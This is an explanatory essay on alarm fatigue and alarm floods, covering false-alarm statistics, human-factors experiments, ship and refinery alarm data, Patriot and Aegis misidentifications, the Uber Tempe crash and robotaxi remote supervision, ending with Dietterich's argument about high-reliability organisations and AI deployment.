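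A nuisance alarm requires no action, or keeps repeating after the operator has understood it. Some nuisance alarms are false, as when steam sets off a smoke detector. Others are true but useless, such as a low-pressure alarm on a pump that an engineer has just switched off. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. Engineers in the process industries usually set the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes.

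Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that were false or needed no action. People learn it over weeks or months, and it can make an officer ignore a single alarm on a quiet night. Overload happens in the moment and can overwhelm a well-rested operator who trusts every alarm but has 200 to read in five minutes. More accurate alarms reduce fatigue but may do little about overload, since every alarm in a flood can be true.

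### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Suppose a detector checks for a hazard that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 99 per cent of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(hazard | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

In 100,000 checks there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 safe cases, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

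A detector that caught all 100 hazards would hardly change the result, because nearly all the alarms come from safe cases. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Frequent checking makes this harder. A program that compares two compasses every second makes 86,400 comparisons a day, so even one false result in 10,000 would produce about nine false alarms daily.

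### The choice between misses and false alarms

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm sounds. The compass program could wait until the two readings had disagreed by three degrees for a minute, but it would respond later to a real fault and might miss a small one. In the example above, a stricter setting might catch 90 per cent of hazards and give false alarms in 0.5 per cent of safe cases.

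| Setting | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |

The strict setting avoids about 4,500 false alarms but misses nine more hazards. The sensitive setting is therefore better if missing a hazard is more than 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for a fire at sea.

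But this calculation assumes that people respond to every alarm. If the sensitive setting's false alarms led operators to ignore one real alarm in ten, they would respond to only 89 hazards. With the strict setting, they would respond to 90 if they still responded to every alarm.

Designers also have their own reasons to prefer sensitive settings. The maker of a fuel pump may be blamed for a missing alarm, but the crew has to deal with any false ones. Regulators and shipbuilders have sometimes responded to accidents by requiring more alarms. Each addition can be reasonable, but together they can produce more alarms than the crew can handle.

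### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People often respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, about nine in ten participants did roughly this, responding to more alarms when more were real. This is a poor strategy unless people can tell which alarms are real. If 75 per cent of alarms are real and someone responds to a random 75 per cent, they choose correctly 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they always respond. With the 2 per cent detector, the same habit would mean ignoring 98 per cent of real hazards.

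False alarms and misses also affect people differently. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, used here in the narrower sense of carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half the 80 test trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and the others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

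| Alarm | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Average response time to an announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (unannounced) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |

The cry-wolf effect mainly slowed students' responses. Students with the false-alarm system still responded to 93 per cent of real alarms, but took about four times as long as those with the perfect system, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were slower even than students with no alarm, and they accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

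False alarms reduced reliance as well. Although silence from the system with false alarms always meant that the gauge was safe, students using it tracked the target less accurately during silence than those with the perfect alarm. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found something similar in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where recordings of eye movements showed that frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the instruments and away from their other work.

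Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their evidence is strong for the gauge task but weaker for tracking, where the two faulty systems did not differ significantly. With about eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, far more than 2 per cent, so the delays might be longer with a typical rare hazard.

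Improving a detector does not guarantee that people will make better use of it. McCarley (2020) gave people a fairly accurate aid that also reported a level of certainty. They still used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's, largely because they disregarded it too often.

### The 70 per cent rule

According to a widely quoted rule, an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no aid. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon derived the rule in 2007 from 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77.

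Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect. They excluded several studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others. Their crossover point was 65 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, which included Wickens and Dixon, and without those two studies there would have been no crossover point. One of them was the student experiment with the gauge.

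The rule also depends on how one counts the times a detector is correctly silent. The detector with 98 per cent false alarms is right in 95 per cent of all checks, because it is usually silent when nothing is wrong. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed their 65 per cent threshold if they counted every correct silence and failed if they counted none.

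Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of an alarm's warnings that are real and people's performance in the 12 studies they used. So a designer who needs a threshold should test the alarm with the people who will use it, at close to the real hazard rate.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known alarm flood came before the explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm had disturbed several parts of the plant that morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not drain out. The excess reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

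According to HSE's investigators, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, and in the last 11 minutes two operators had to recognise and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The operators treated individual symptoms, and their screens gave them no good overview of what was entering and leaving each part of the plant. A simple comparison of the two flows could have shown that liquid was building up.

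This was overload more than alarm fatigue. The plant was in trouble, and many of the alarms were true. More accurate sensors would have fixed the false valve reading, but two people still could not have worked through the other alarms as fast as they came in.

### What crews hear on ships

Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, began a study of alarms at sea in 2023. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry Volume 1* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports on visits to 15 ships and a survey of 65 watchkeepers. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) adds an analysis of engine room alarm logs from 11 ships. *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (Lloyd's Register, 2026) draws on the same analysis.

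The watchkeepers judged that only 29 per cent of their ten most typical alarms required action. The figure was 26 per cent in a late-1990s survey of 96 control-room operators on land. Thirty-eight per cent of the engineers and 19 per cent of the bridge officers said that during a major fault or a demanding operation they always had to accept alarms without time to read them.

Crews do not notice many of the alarms. On one large cruise ship, the logs recorded an average of 105 alarms an hour, while the engineers had estimated 22, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, observers counted 163 alarms on the bridge in 2 hours and 41 minutes, but the officers guessed 50 to 70. The officers were navigating mainly by looking out of the windows, while most of the alarms came from the radar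 and the electronic chart.

News coverage of the 2026 report repeated several striking figures, some of which need correcting or explaining.

| Published figure | What Lloyd's Register's data support |
|---|---|
| 40 million alarm events | These are log entries. Even the busiest ship's average of about 2,600 alarms a day would give only some 5 million alarms in 2,000 days |
| A peak of 2,600 alarms a day | This is an average. On its worst day, one cruise ship had about 22,500 |
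| 63 per cent of rest periods broken | Five ships, ranging from 30 to 94 per cent. Their simple average is 67 per cent |
| 4,691 alarms in ten minutes | Correct, on one cruise ship. The lowest peak was 21, on a tanker |

Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* also reports that fewer than half of the 11 ships kept below 30 alarms an hour. That threshold is lenient, because the international standard on alarm management gives about six an hour as an acceptable average and twelve as the most an operator can manage. None of the ships met the standard's limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes.

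These ships have engine rooms designed to run unattended, so engineers are supposed to sleep between ten at night and six in the morning unless something requires their attention. On the worst of the five ships, at least one alarm sounded on 94 nights out of 100.

Crews have found ways to cope, some of them dangerous. One captain wrote that taping over the buzzer had been about the only way to make it quieter, and that the helmsman could not always hear orders over the noise. Some crews physically bypass alarm circuits. Another watchkeeper said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." On one ship, engineers could acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so in an emergency two of them had to stop other work to do this.

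The most common workaround is to silence an alarm without acknowledging it. On some systems, the alarm then can't sound the next time the reading passes its limit. An engineer on such a system who silences a fuel tank alarm because the level keeps hovering around the limit will get no warning when the tank begins to overflow. During one cruise ship's departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical.

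Lloyd's Register chose ships with good safety records, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. But three of the 11 ships were cruise ships, which had by far the highest alarm peaks, and none were container ships or bulk carriers. Lloyd's Register also sells advice on alarm management, so it has a financial interest in the problem. The logs are still strong evidence that some crews receive far more alarms than they can use.

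The link to accidents is less certain. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) lists three accidents, including the *Viking Sky* blackout, to which Lloyd's Register says alarm fatigue directly contributed. About 1,000 alarms sounded on the *Viking Sky* in the first ten seconds after the power failed. The alarms made it harder for the crew to find the fault, but they did not cause the blackout, and they are a clearer example of overload than of fatigue.

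### Designing fewer and better alarms

Two documents guide most alarm management on land. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, is a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and IEC 62682 is the international standard for the process industries. Under both, the owner has to manage alarms for as long as the plant runs. The owner first writes down what counts as an alarm and how to set priorities. Engineers then review each proposed alarm, design and test the ones they keep, measure how the system performs in use and control any later changes.

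In a review called rationalisation, engineers ask of every proposed alarm what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and whether there is time to do it. A reminder that a spa pool will need more chemicals tomorrow fails this test and belongs on a maintenance list. On one cruise ship, the spa pool treatment plant set off about 97,000 engine room alarms in a year.

Other remedies deal with particular kinds of nuisance:

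- **Deadband:** An alarm that sounds at 90 degrees clears only when the temperature falls below, say, 87, so a reading that wobbles around 90 does not set it off repeatedly.
- **Suppression by design:** The system blocks the low-pressure alarm while the pump is deliberately off, and restores it when the pump starts.
- **Shelving:** An operator can silence a faulty alarm for a limited time, and the system keeps a visible list so that colleagues know about it.
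- **Priorities:** Operators see the few alarms with the most serious and urgent consequences first.

Suppressing alarms can also make a flood of them manageable. After a blackout, for example, a single alarm for the loss of power could replace hundreds from machines that stopped because of it. The system would still have to show any machine that should have stopped but didn't. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues warn that such a machine is almost impossible to spot during a flood.

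The best comparison cited comes from two pairs of similar production units at one industrial site. The newer units had about 40 per cent more monitored points than the older ones, but engineers had rationalised all their alarms. In steady operation, the newer units averaged about one alarm every ten minutes. The older units had two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, even though only the newer units had an emergency shutdown during the three months studied. The newer equipment may also have been better in other ways, so rationalisation may not explain the whole difference.

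On ships already in service, the ten most frequent alarms made up 39 per cent of all alarms on average, against a target of no more than 5 per cent. One of the researchers spent seven days on a cruise ship and, with its engineers, dealt with six of the top ten; the owner later dealt with the other four. Many of the causes were ordinary mechanical faults, such as two valves in the steam plant mounted the wrong way round.

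The figures in the 2025 paper don't establish the claim in Lloyd's Register's press release that this project cut the ship's alarms by almost 50 per cent over six months. The reported reduction is the total number of alarms that the ten sources had produced in the previous six months, about 223,500. It is therefore an estimate that assumes none of the ten would ever sound again after the repairs. Testing the claim would require comparing the ship's total alarms before and after. Fewer alarms would also be only part of the answer, since nobody has measured whether the crew now responds faster to the important ones.

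IMO plans to adopt a standard for engine control room alarms in 2028. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026) traces the decision to the *Viking Sky* investigation. A standard for bridge alarms has existed since 2010, but the ship in the Strait of Gibraltar averaged about one alarm a minute while complying with it. IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers, told the meeting that copying the bridge standard would be wrong because engineers are not always in the control room and use alarms to work out how a fault is spreading through connected machines. It recommended following IEC 62682 instead.

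### Weak signals and fewer alarms

HRO theory seems to favour keeping even brief alarms. An operator preoccupied with failure wants to know about a position sensor that drops out for three seconds, because it may be the first sign of something worse. An engineer who follows IEC 62682 would probably remove that alarm, since the sensor recovers before anyone can act. The cruise ship's steam plant supports both views. Its temperature alarms were a nuisance that crews had learned to live with, but they were also accurate evidence that someone had installed two valves wrongly.

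An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately whether to record a signal and whether to interrupt someone with it. The sensor dropout can go into a log that an engineer reads the next morning, when there is time to check whether it has happened before. The carrier crews who listened in on the arresting-gear settings likewise followed the operation without having to answer every message.

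According to The Maritime Executive, Lloyd's Register's researchers warn that removing alarms or changing their settings before repairing the equipment could hide the underlying fault. If engineers had only widened the temperature limits on the steam plant, the alarms would have stopped and the valves would have stayed the wrong way round. Both HRO theory and alarm management require someone to find out why an alarm keeps sounding.

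A log does not solve the problem of rare hazards, because someone still has to find the few important entries among thousands, as with the warnings before Three Mile Island. The reviewer has more time than the operator and can look for repeated entries, but only if the owner pays for that time.

Some weak signals matter only in combination and only for a few minutes. A brief sensor dropout means little in calm weather, but it matters much more if a generator has just failed and the ship is 50 metres from a platform, and then it should not wait until morning. Designers can raise the dropout's priority in situations they have foreseen. In situations they haven't foreseen, operators need a display where they can check for minor faults. This takes up less of their attention than an alarm, but it works only if they look.

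### One operator, several ships

These problems grow when an operator ashore supervises several ships. A limit of ten alarms in ten minutes reflects what one person can handle, so an operator with four ships can take only about a quarter as many from each. Four ships as noisy as the cruise ship with 105 alarms an hour would produce seven alarms a minute. A cargo ship should be much quieter, but in records from ships with unattended engine rooms, between 38 and 84 per cent of four-to-six-hour periods contained at least one alarm. If four ships each matched the best figure, independently of one another, only 15 per cent of their operator's periods would pass without an alarm.

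*Design and Challenges of an Autonomous Ship Alarm Monitoring System* (Bouanani, Sandabad and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the alarms from 12 identical bulk carriers among engineers of different ranks. A junior engineer ashore receives the alarms of four ships, a more senior one backs up six and a chief engineer covers all 12. They have 45 minutes to respond to a low-risk alarm, 30 for medium risk and 10 for high. They have only three for an alarm of an unknown type, which fits the HRO principle of not explaining away what one doesn't understand.

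One of their scenarios starts with a medium-risk alarm on ship A. Ship B raises another after 10 minutes, and ship C raises a high-risk one after 15. The junior engineer turns to ship C. When ship D also raises a high-risk alarm, the system passes it to the senior engineer. The first two problems have become urgent because no one dealt with them, so they go to the chief. Four alarms in less than 20 minutes now occupy all three levels of engineer, and the chief can no longer help with the other eight ships.

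The paper describes a concept rather than a trial, and it assumes that the data link always works and that the engineers eventually solve every problem. It also treats each alarm as one clear fault, whereas a blackout on ship C could add 1,000 alarms to the queue in ten seconds. Sorting alerts by ship, as the IMO's code requires, would keep those alarms from hiding a fire alarm on ship D, but the operator dealing with the blackout might still not check ship D's list.

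Checking an alarm is also harder from land. The students in Dixon's experiment could look at the gauge, and the officers off Gibraltar could look out of the window. An engineer on board can walk to a pump and feel whether it is hot. A remote operator may have only another reading from the same sensor. If checking is slow or impossible, the operator must either act on alarms that are mostly false or ignore some that are real. A second, independent sensor or a camera on the pump would let the operator check, so a crewless ship may need more instruments than a crewed one, even as its designers try to reduce the number of alarms.

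A shore centre has one advantage over a single crew, which is that it can compare ships. If a cooling pump on one ship shows a brief drop in pressure, the engineers on board may reasonably dismiss it. Someone ashore who sees the same drop on five sister ships has good reason to suspect a design fault, and can have the pumps inspected before any of them fail. But that person needs time to study the fleet's logs, and an operator answering the alarms of four ships is unlikely to have that time.

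## Air defence crews and driverless cars as test cases

The crew of an air defence battery may have one minute to decide whether a missile or a friendly aircraft triggered an alarm, and either mistake can kill people. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis systems automate this work in similar ways, but the two services have taught their crews to use the automation differently. If the organisation determines how well people supervise a machine, the two services' records should also differ.

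### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

A Patriot crew in a control station watches tracks, the symbols that show where the radar has found aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if the crew approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Early studies suggested that its software could not handle ambiguous cases reliably, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

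But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, and after the 2003 war a specialist from the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

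Hawley's account describes his own foresight, but an independent review supports its main point. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operation in 2003 was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew below were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered every such missile in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria.

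The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, because its transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. A second, unencrypted code might have identified it, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew less about what other aircraft were nearby.

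The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. An American inquiry, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. As at Three Mile Island, the operators made the outcome worse by doing what their organisation had taught them.

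Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, which the missile hit, killing the pilot.

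The standby rule resembles the temporary fixes of just-for-now mode, in which operators can create hazards for themselves. It gave commanders their second look, but it also meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had broken launch procedures, though the public summary did not say which ones. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both can be true, since soldiers can break one rule while following the broader habits they learned in training.

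According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. Patriot's two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they made up two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. This difficulty arises with any detector whose targets are rare, because even a low error rate can make a large share of its detections false.

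The board blamed equipment as well as training. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and links between air defence units were poor. A better-trained crew in March 2003 would still have received no transponder reply and had no proper link to headquarters. But the crew might have doubted the display, and in the Tornado's case a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown.

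Hawley says that Patriot units were not high reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017. One reason is that soldiers leave hands-on jobs before they become proficient. Turnover seemed to help on aircraft carriers, but crews there practised their real task all day. Patriot crews mostly wait. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

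The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's identifications and to practise incidents like those of 2003. It did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

Aegis, which defends US Navy ships, can also identify and fire on threats without a human command. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the two services built opposite biases into how they use very similar systems.

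| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred way of working** | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the automation is on |
| **Emphasis in training** | Rote drills, speed and trust in the system | Equipment may be faulty, and responsibility lies with the crew |
| **Typical mistake** | Accepting a wrong identification | Overlooking correct information |

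Patriot's mistaken engagements did not depend only on its operating mode. In some of the 2003 incidents, Kahn and colleagues note, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the mistaken engagement. Hawley makes the same point when he calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, suggests that only a high reliability organisation can use autonomous weapons safely. According to the summary of his book in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the Navy overhauled its Aegis training after a disaster in 1988 and adopted many practices of such organisations.

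The Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending, and according to the American Homefront Project (2025), they believed it was an F-14 fighter on an attack run.

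The *Vincennes* case shows that keeping people in charge of identification doesn't stop them from seeing what they expect to see. A crew that had trusted the machine more might have held fire. The case is a weaker objection to Scharre, because the Navy made its reforms in response to the disaster.

The evidence for those reforms also has a gap. Kahn and colleagues draw partly on a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that identification equipment may be faulty but also says that if time is short and the correct response does not come, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that advice could well have shot down the Tornado too.

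### A later test on the *Gettysburg*

A much better test of the reformed Navy came on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea. The Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after the crew ejected. Its second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

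TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed several times during the deployment, and the sailors on watch were unaware it was down. The ship's data link had also deteriorated, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. People ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up to stop a mistake. They held the captain responsible but concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting.

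These are failures of the habits that HRO theory recommends. Nobody treated the repeated faults as a warning, the people on watch lacked an accurate picture of their equipment, and junior sailors did not stop the launch as a carrier's deck crew might have. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

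A defender of Scharre could say that the *Gettysburg* was no longer operating as a high reliability organisation. That argument would be circular if the shooting were the only evidence, but an inspector could have counted the days of joint training and the unreported faults before anyone fired. The Navy could check whether, among the more than 30 American warships that took part in the fighting, those with more such warning signs misidentified more aircraft.

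Without that comparison, the contrast between the services only partly holds. The Army's training is consistent with the mistakes its crews made in 2003, and the *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake, but neither case shows which service makes fewer mistakes per decision. The *Gettysburg* shooting was the Navy's first of this kind since 1988, according to the American Homefront Project, but for most of those 36 years its ships rarely had to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. The danger also extends to crews from other countries. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

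### The Uber test car in Tempe

The supervisor of a self-driving car on a public road can have even longer stretches with nothing to do. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat was meant to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

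The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator had just looked down towards her phone, and she did not look up until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 metres a second. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would need about 59 metres to stop.

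The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. She had completed the route 73 times before with the software driving. The safety board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. The company had no dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017 each test car had carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The second employee had not officially been a lookout, but would have seen what the driver was doing.

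Uber could have used the cameras inside its cars to help monitor operators. But managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have inferred from 18 cases found by such infrequent checks that many more were going undetected.

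In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that it makes no sense for the board to name the operator as the cause and Uber only as a contributor, because so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. He is right that no company should rely on unbroken attention under those conditions. But watching a show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, and an operator can choose not to do it. A company can expect and guard against both, whoever is to blame.

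Uber's engineering mattered as well. The company had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also programmed its software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and relied on the operator instead.

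The Uber case is poor evidence for blaming the organisation rather than the machine, because Uber both failed to watch its operators and made their attention the last defence. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour. Making these changes together was sensible, but it means nobody can tell from Uber's later record which mattered most.

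### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have since taken the supervisor out of the car. Waymo, the largest in the United States, employs remote assistants who do not steer the cars. When a car encounters something it can't interpret, such as a blocked lane, it sends an assistant camera images and a question. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the software can use or reject the advice.

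In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. That is far more than the six ships once planned for a single operator, but the assistants wait for requests from the cars and do not have to watch them for signs of trouble. This avoids the prolonged monitoring that failed in Tempe, but it depends on the software detecting when a car needs help, because an assistant can't correct a mistake that the software misses.

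Like other systems with a high fan-out, the arrangement can also be overloaded when many vehicles need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation first. Waymo said that the surge of requests caused a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

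California's rules deal mainly with cars that get in the way. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, companies must staff an emergency telephone line and fit cars with a device that lets police and firefighters speak to remote staff. They must also direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to. Police can report a car's traffic violations to the state. None of these requirements limits how many cars one assistant may cover.

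Freeways are harder for remote staff because a car can't safely stop in a fast lane and wait for an answer. At 65 miles an hour, it travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had issued two recalls by the end of the month, one of them still without a fix.

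Acting on near misses before anyone is hurt is what HRO theory recommends, though here an outside regulator acted before the company did.

Waymo has a good record on city streets. The same Fortune article reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance provides good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving over the same distance would lead to about three.

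### Dietterich's argument for a limit on deployment

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, read Scharre's account of Aegis and drew a general rule from it. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues roughly as follows:

- Powerful technology magnifies the effects of design errors and human failures.
- A human organisation deploys every AI system, so what matters is how the people and the software perform together.
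- Where errors could be catastrophic, the combination must work as a high reliability organisation to avoid them.
- In some settings, no organisation could achieve this.
- Nobody should therefore deploy AI in those settings.

Dietterich's example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 wanted people, but it also gave 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage these errors at an event by having people check every alarm and study the mistakes. But an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm from a body camera. He finds it hard to imagine any organisation that could make this use safe.

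Dietterich also wants software itself to follow HRO principles, for example by watching for anomalies and sending each problem to the person best able to solve it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. Dietterich further proposes that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence or complacency and halt operations if it finds either. That would suit face recognition better than air defence, where halting a battery during a missile attack leaves people undefended.

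The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is open to a strong objection. A machine may be safer than the people it replaces even if the organisation around it is ordinary. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance. If Waymo's figure is right, its cars would have 18. A less careful company's cars could have four times as many as Waymo's, or 72, and still be safer than human drivers. Banning those cars until the company became highly reliable would lead to 28 more injury crashes over the same distance, because people would drive instead.

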